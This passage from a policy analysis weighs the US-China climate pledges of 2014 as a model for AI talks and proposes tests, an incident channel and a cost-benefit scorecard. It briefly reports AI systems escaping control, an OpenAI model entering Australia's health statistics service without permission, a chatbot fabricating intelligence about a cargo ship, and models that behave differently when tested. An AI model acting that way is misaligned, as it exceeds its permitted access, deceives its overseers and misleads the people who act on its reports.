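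The two governments used the same method again. In September 2015 they recommended that the Paris reporting rules give flexibility to developing countries "that need it in light of their capacities", as the Congressional Research Service (2015) noted. Article 13 of the Paris Agreement says almost exactly that. In 2023 Kerry and Xie carried language from another joint statement into the outcome of that year's UN climate conference, according to Wang and Bland's *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*.

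### How much the announcement caused

Assessing his own work in an interview for NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern called the announcement the "single most important event" on the way to Paris. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), also a self-assessment, claimed that the two countries' leadership was "a major contributor" to the agreement.

Eckersley's *Rethinking leadership*, a study of the negotiations, supports only part of the claim. The United States had proposed in 2013 that countries set their own targets, and all parties accepted the idea in Warsaw that November, a year before the Beijing announcement. Eckersley finds that the announcement was meant to energise the talks and that it did ease the dispute over what rich and poor countries should each be obliged to do. But within weeks, in Lima, China was again defending the firewall, the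 strict division between the two groups' obligations, and it helped to broker compromises only in the last days of the Paris talks.

The announcement therefore had little influence on the form of the Paris Agreement but a good deal on its wording. Negotiators might have found another phrase without it, but they had already been trying for years without success.

The announcement's effect on confidence is harder to judge. Stern says it persuaded other governments that a deal was possible, and more than 180 countries had put forward targets by the time the Paris conference met. However, the Warsaw decision had already invited them to do so, and the European Union had settled its own target in October 2014. Some countries plausibly offered more, or offered it sooner, because China had acted, but nobody can say how many.

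The weakest claim is that the announcement cut Chinese emissions. The Global Energy Institute, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called China's peak "business as usual". It cited an International Energy Agency forecast of a peak shortly after 2030 and an ExxonMobil forecast of one in 2025. Researchers who wanted strong climate policy came to a similar view. CCCEP (2015), a British centre for climate economics, thought a peak by 2025 was much more likely than one as late as 2030.

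Other modellers expected Chinese emissions to keep growing until 2040 or later without new policies. The forecasts differ partly because the Energy Agency assumed that China would carry out policies it had already announced. Meeting the target did require effort, but Beijing had chosen most of that effort for its own reasons, including air pollution in its cities. The pledge was therefore what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, writing about treaties, call shallow, but it still helped to produce a global agreement.

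### What became of the targets

| Pledge of November 2014 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| United States: 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | 18% below in 2025 |
| China: emissions peak around 2030 | Probable peak in March 2024 |
| China: about 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 | Just under 20% in 2024 |

The United States delivered about two-thirds of its promised emissions cut, according to a preliminary estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group, which also found that US emissions rose 2.4% in 2025. Obama's main policy for reaching the target, a set of limits on power plants, never took effect.

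China's CO2 emissions seem to have peaked about six years early. They have plateaued since March 2024, according to Myllyvirta's *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 they fell by a further 3.1% (Myllyvirta, *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, 2026). Part of that drop came from an oil crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and China is still building coal plants, so a later and higher peak remains possible.

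The United States missed its target and has now left the Paris Agreement twice. Wang and Bland report that when Kerry visited China in 2021 and 2023, Chinese negotiators brought up the first withdrawal as a cautionary tale. The agreement survived both exits. Each of the other countries had set its own target, so none had to renegotiate when the United States left. Gibson, who studies climate negotiations, sees signs that other countries are taking over some of the leadership.

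### Does the model transfer to AI?

Outsiders can measure emissions reasonably well. Myllyvirta estimates China's from statistics on fuel, power and cement, and can say within months whether they rose. Even so, China and the United States argued from the Copenhagen climate conference to the Paris one over who would check the reports. Nobody can measure the abilities of AI models as well. Even the gap between Chinese and American models is in dispute, and a model's dangerous skills may not show up in an overall score. An AI pledge that copied the climate targets would therefore have to cover something visible, such as which models a government institute tests before release.

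The lack of a treaty process for AI is a bigger obstacle. In 2014 Stern and Xie had a convention in force, a yearly conference, an agreed format for targets and a deadline in Paris. When the Lima talks stalled, negotiators could add Stern and Xie's wording to an existing draft. The Montreal Protocol provided an even better framework for the HFC deal. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has met only once and does not write treaties. Washington also wanted a UN climate agreement in 2014, whereas Trump rejects global control of AI.

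A dispute about AI resembles the one over the firewall between developed and developing countries in the climate talks. Many developing countries want access to the technology, while some governments want to restrict it for safety. China has influence with the first group and American companies make the most capable models, so a formula acceptable to both China and the United States might help other countries agree. But the formula would have to be included in an international text, and for now the only one available is at best a summary of a discussion.

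The comparison is also weaker because AI moves faster than climate change. Greenhouse gases do their harm by building up over decades, and the nine months of secret preparation used only about 5% of the time remaining until the end of 2030. In AI, nine months is longer than China's average lag behind the United States. A country that cut emissions more slowly than promised could also catch up later, whereas a developer that breaks a promise of restraint may gain a lead that others cannot close. If one government quits an AI agreement, the other therefore has a much stronger reason to quit too than China had after the American withdrawals from Paris.

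The most important difference may be that the climate targets required less sacrifice. China gained cleaner air, more secure energy and new export industries from the policies behind its target, and the United States was already burning more gas and less coal. Restraint on frontier AI offers few such benefits, because each government would have to give up capability it wants. Some narrower measures would still benefit both countries at home, such as defending banks and power grids against AI-assisted hacking, or finding out that a model is dangerous before its developer publishes it.

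In one respect, a bilateral agreement suits AI better than it suited climate. The United States and China produced a little over a third of the world's greenhouse gases in 2014, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, so they could not solve the problem without persuading other countries to act. But they build most frontier AI, so a measure they both adopted would bring much of its benefit even if no other country followed.

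A realistic AI version of the Beijing announcement would thus be modest. On the same day, each government could state what it will do at home about testing and incident reports, in whatever form suits its own system. They could time the statements for the UN dialogue in May 2027. Such pledges would probably be shallow, as China's was in 2014, and would not slow a race. But they would give other governments something concrete to match, and engineers could check some of what was pledged. The announcement would also require negotiators with time for the subject. Stern estimates he met Xie more than a hundred times, while Bessent and He Lifeng also have to handle tariffs.

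### Has any AI step spread yet?

In 2024, China co-sponsored an American UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on building AI capacity. This looks similar to Lima, but neither resolution is binding or covers military uses.

The UN General Assembly had no joint US–China text on AI to copy. Washington and Beijing each wrote their own resolution and then supported the other's, and the American one passed two months before their officials first met in Geneva. This mutual support may have spared other countries from taking sides, but it did not last, since the United States later voted against the UN's scientific panel.

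The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is a better test, because it was a bilateral agreement with simple wording. The idea already had wide support when Biden and Xi made the statement. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and about 60 governments endorsed the same principle at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. So the principle spread from a larger group to the US–China channel, the reverse of what happened with the climate phrase. Adding China was still a real gain, because China had endorsed none of the earlier texts.

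The 2024 statement does not appear to have spread to other countries. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but without the support of the United States or Russia. The three-way summit in Shenzhen was the obvious occasion for Russia to join the 2024 statement, but published accounts of the summit's declaration mention no commitment on AI. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached the same week extends human involvement to more kinds of military operation but does not bring in other countries.

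The incident channel is too new to judge. The Dutch-led call for sharing incident reports came before Trump and Xi agreed on their channel, so the early warning that nine governments promised each other in the Paris Declaration may not have followed the US–China example. If Washington and Beijing agree on a definition of a serious incident, a better test will be whether those nine governments adopt it.

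## How to judge whether the talks succeeded

If the nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration adopted a US–China definition of an AI incident, the talks would have had some influence abroad. But that could take years and would not prove that anyone was safer. Officials in Washington and Beijing need earlier, more direct tests that a meeting can fail, because the people who held it will usually call it a success. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that an understanding on military AI was among the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne.

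### Writing the tests first

The tests officials write before a round of talks need deadlines, because it is hard to show that a promise without a deadline has been broken. The three-way declaration in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but, as The Korea Times noted, gave no time frame.

Two sets of tests for the November round of the AI Dialogue were public in advance. The first came from a Brookings event on 6 October, described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two worthwhile results, and Kyle Chan of Brookings hoped for both and thought them feasible. The second came from Bessent's speech of 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

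| Test | Who set it | Public result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue | Sheehan and Chan | No date for another round |
| Create a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders | Sheehan and Chan | Agreed in principle in September; no operating rules |
| Exchange methods for testing models before release | Bessent | Neither government has reported an exchange |
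| Exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command | Bessent | Bessent reported an understanding on military operations |

The November talks were disappointing by these tests, and all three men who set the tests support holding talks. Some of the work may have happened in private, since engineers who compare testing methods have little reason to announce it. An outsider should therefore mark the third test "unknown" rather than "failed", though an official with access to the delegation's notes can judge it more accurately.

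The fourth test is too vague because almost any remark about human control would pass it. To pass a stricter version, both governments would have to publish, by a set date, the same sentence about which military decisions require a human.

### Recording the starting point

An evaluator also needs a baseline from before the talks, which is hard to establish for AI incidents. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, cites two counts. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before. CLTR, a British think tank, had logged 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control by August 2026, including 306 in July. An official who took the baseline from one count and the later figure from the other could report almost any trend.

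A better measure is how long a warning takes to reach the people affected, because the incident channel is supposed to shorten that time. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model got into Australia's health statistics service in June 2026, about three months before the prime minister disclosed it. Australian officials may have known sooner, so the true warning time could be shorter. Each government could calculate this delay for past accidents that reached the other country.

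Other facts about the starting point are easier to collect. Officials can record who would take an urgent call about AI today, which tests each country requires before a company releases a model, and which precautions their own government has in place.

### Process, output, conduct and risk

Governments tend to confuse four kinds of result: process, output, changes in conduct and risk reduction. A meeting is part of the process, which may produce an output such as a written definition or a telephone number. Conduct changes if, for example, a ministry then orders developers to report escaped agents within a day. Risk falls if emergencies become rarer, shorter or less likely to end in a confrontation. Officials have the most control over process and the least over risk, so they concentrate on process in their readouts.

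The dates below run from the Washington agreement of late September 2026.

| | 3 months (late December 2026) | 12 months (September 2027) | 36 months (September 2029) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Both governments name a date and agenda for the next round | Two more rounds, with some of the same technical staff | Rounds continue under the next US president |
| Output | Contacts for the incident channel; a draft threshold | An agreed written definition of a serious incident; a completed exercise | A definition revised after real use |
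| Conduct | Each government tells its developers whom to alert | New reporting or testing rules in both countries | Each side has sent a real warning and acted on one |
| Risk | Too early to judge | Faster responses in exercises | Shorter warning times in real incidents |

The first check comes soon after the Miami summit in mid-December, where the two presidents could easily announce a date and contacts. The last comes eight months after a new American president takes office, so it also tests whether the AI Dialogue can continue after the president who agreed to it has left.

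The lower rows matter more than the upper ones. A Chinese engineer improving a safety test after an informal conversation is worth more than two formal rounds that change nothing.

### What would have happened anyway

If AI accidents become rarer in 2027, the reason may be the companies' own actions rather than the talks. In September, before Xi arrived in Washington, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was scaling back its AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). OpenAI also asked governments and infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing threat information.

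A comparison with countries outside the channel can help separate the effect of the talks from other causes. Suppose the average delay in warning about American AI accidents that reach Chinese networks falls from 90 days to 10, while the delay for accidents that reach other countries falls from 90 days to 40 over the same year. Something other than the channel, such as better monitoring by the companies, probably explains 50 days of the 80-day improvement. The talks could account for the other 30.

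These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would rest on only a few accidents. It could also understate the talks' effect, because using the channel with China might teach American officials to warn every country faster, which would improve the other countries' figures too.

### A scorecard for the rounds so far

| Round | Reported by both governments | Reported by one only | Carried out so far | Highest level reached |
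|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risk | United States: its complaint about Chinese misuse. China: its objection to American restrictions | No second session under Biden | Process |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing significant | Outsiders cannot check | Output |
| New York, September 2026 | A discussion of AI during trade talks | United States: a hotline and a search for common ground on runaway agents | The presidents adopted the hotline idea within a week | Process |
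| Washington, September 2026 | The AI Dialogue, the incident channel and an exchange in November | United States: Xi's agreement to the term "super intelligence" | No published rules for the channel; no confirmed separate session in November | Output |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A discussion of AI risk | United States: human involvement in military operations | Nothing visible | Output, if China confirms it |

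No round has yet led to a documented change in either government's conduct. This is not very surprising for the 2026 rounds, since the Washington round was only ten weeks ago, but the Geneva round was two and a half years ago.

American and Chinese analysts read the Washington summit differently. In the collection by Bresnick and colleagues, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute summed it up as "pageantry and procrastination". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable, ABC News reported. Cooper was judging the whole summit, not just AI. So far the AI results fit his description better, but the effort Wang described would take at least a year to show results.

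The September talks did pass one small test of resilience. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model. Wang Zhiyuan points out that Beijing answered the accusation and still sent its delegation to New York 12 days later.

### Did China confirm the military understanding?

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways during a single interview. The broadest version was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. A system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an operator would break the first version, but perhaps not the other two.

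China does not appear to have confirmed any of them. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control of AI but nothing about military decisions or the incident channel. A Chinese spokesperson may have taken a question about them at a routine briefing since then, but no confirmation is known. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published the sentence about nuclear weapons.

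China's silence about an agreement Washington has reported is not a denial, as September showed. On 24 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether China had agreed to the dialogue and hotline that Bessent had described. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, pointed to what China had already published about the trade talks and suggested asking the responsible department, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？外交部回应* (2026). China confirmed both on 26 September, less than a week after the New York session. This time about two weeks have passed, so the precedent is already less reassuring. For now, the correct way to record the agreement is "reported by Washington, unconfirmed by Beijing".

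Even a confirmed understanding might not prevent the most likely kind of mistake. Wang Zhiyuan recounts a CNN report of 18 September about an incident that spring, during the American conflict with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

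If that account is accurate, humans were involved throughout and made the decision, but they relied on false evidence generated by AI. The operation would have complied with Bessent's wording, and a second person stopped it by checking the evidence. A more useful pledge would require someone to verify any AI-generated intelligence before a military acts on it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether either military had adopted such a rule, though the United States could publish part of its own.

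### The incident channel

Each of the September texts has one sentence on the channel, and by mid-November the two governments had published no threshold, staffing plan or follow-up procedure for it. In late September, Wang Zhiyuan said the channel was still a concept and that it was not settled who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, or whether one government may set the threshold alone. China had not said clearly which of its agencies would run its end of the channel.

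Sam Bresnick thinks the channel is unlikely to be useful, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during crises. The unanswered calls on the defence hotline support his view. His doubt applies in full if a Chinese company loses control of an AI agent, since Washington would need Beijing to report it. But it matters less if an American agent breaks into Chinese networks, because Beijing would only have to read Washington's warning.

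Most serious accidents made public in the summer of 2026 involved American models, though Chinese companies may disclose less. Even so, the channel could at first be useful mainly for Washington to explain American accidents before Beijing mistakes one for an attack. That use would make the channel worth having even if Bresnick is right about China.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, offers another argument for trying by pointing to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. LaRoche also warns that the United States and China haven't agreed on when to give notice or how to respond to it, which is a reason to finish the channel rather than abandon it. The limited sharing that Chan proposes could begin with already public information, so that staff can practise before anyone has to reveal something sensitive.

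A working channel needs at least four things.

- Named contacts. Each government needs a duty office with deputies, interpreters and someone who understands AI incidents, at all hours. Its own developers also need to know how to reach that office, or it will have nothing to pass on.
- A threshold. If the two governments had exchanged an alert for every case in CLTR's July count, they would have sent about ten a day, and staff would soon have ignored them. If one case in a hundred qualified, there would have been three in the month. One possible threshold is that an AI system has entered a network in the other country without permission, or is likely to do so within a day. The two sides should also decide whether a false intelligence report like the one about the cargo ship counts.
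- Test messages. One a month, at an unannounced hour, would be enough to learn something. An office that answers on time only half the time would pass at least 11 of 12 tests about three times in a thousand. An office that answers 90% of messages on time would manage it about two times in three. As with the defence hotline, a good record in calm months would prove little about a crisis, but a bad one would be a clear warning.
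- A reply time. The duty officer could confirm receipt within an hour, and the government could send a considered answer within a day. If the first reply admits nothing, Beijing can authorise staff to send it without asking their leaders each time.

So far the two governments have agreed to build a channel, but outsiders cannot tell how much progress they have made. The governments could publish whether a duty office exists and how many tests it has passed without revealing any incident. They can keep the telephone numbers and the details of the threshold secret.

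### What a round must achieve to pay for itself

A simple calculation shows how little a cheap round needs to accomplish. Suppose that a round costs 1 unit, counting officials' time and any small concessions, and that a working incident channel would avert a loss of 200. The round pays if

(reduction in the chance of the loss) × 200 > 1

The reduction must therefore exceed 1/200, or 0.5 percentage points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

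An official can estimate the reduction by multiplying three probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an emergency in which the channel would matter, a 30% chance that a working channel would then avert the loss, and a 20% chance that the round produces a channel that works under pressure. The round would reduce the chance of the loss by 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.6 percentage points, which is just enough to make the round worthwhile.

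Someone who shares Bresnick's doubts might put that last chance at 5%. The reduction then falls to 0.15 points, and the round costs more than it is worth unless it brings other benefits. The break-even chance is about one in six. Two people who agree about the danger and the cost can therefore disagree about the talks if one thinks Beijing is more likely to answer.

Leaks and false reassurance change the result quickly. If false reassurance from the channel leads officials to cut back on their own monitoring, and this raises the chance of the loss by one percentage point, the expected loss rises by 0.01 × 200, or 2 units.

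| Case | Expected cost | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The round alone | 1 | 0.5 points |
| With a 2% chance of a leak that costs 50 | 2 | 1 point |
| With false reassurance | 3 | 1.5 points |
| With a 5% chance of a leak that costs 100 | 6 | 3 points |
| With the larger leak risk and false reassurance | 8 | 4 points |

Even a perfect channel could reduce the chance of the loss by only 3 percentage points in this example (10% × 30%). The larger leak risk alone would cancel that benefit, and adding the risk of false reassurance would mean the round did more harm than good. Officials should therefore make this calculation for each item on the agenda. Delegates can agree on a duty office and a reply time without describing any model, so the leak risk is close to zero. A session on how to get the best performance out of a model is much riskier and needs a much larger benefit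 to justify it.

If officials delay a safeguard or export control to protect the meeting, that delay should also count as a cost. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed would count what Washington learns about Chinese AI as a benefit. If that were worth 0.4 units, the net cost of the basic round would fall to 0.6 and the break-even reduction to 0.3 points. Beijing would count some of the same knowledge as a loss, which is one reason the two governments can judge the same round differently.

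### When to continue, redesign or stop

The rounds are worth continuing if, by September 2027, both governments have staffed the channel, it has passed most of its tests, and at least one agency in each country has changed a rule or procedure as a result. An open disagreement about the threshold would also be a fairly good sign, because it would mean delegates had moved on to specifics.

It would make sense to redesign the talks if the meetings take place but only one government reports each result, or if the presidents keep endorsing human control without saying what it covers. The simplest change would be to give technical staff more of the time and trade officials less. Sheehan suggests that the technical staff discuss how to evaluate the risk of losing control, how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that a model cannot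 escape. Moving towards a treaty would be a mistake for now. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework and replied, "The short answer is no." He cited the lack of data and the two countries' different views of the risks, and suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead.

Officials should keep trying after one missed round, since governments miss dates for many reasons. But if there has been neither another session nor a working contact by September 2027, they should stop and put their time into other work. They should stop sooner if investigators trace a serious leak to the meetings, if Beijing demands access to chips as a condition of attending, or if their own government starts postponing safeguards to keep the talks going. If either government catches the other using the channel to disguise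 a deliberate attack, it should immediately stop relying on the other's messages.

The two governments can end the rounds of talks and still keep the channel open. A duty office costs little to run, and they may need it most when they have stopped meeting.
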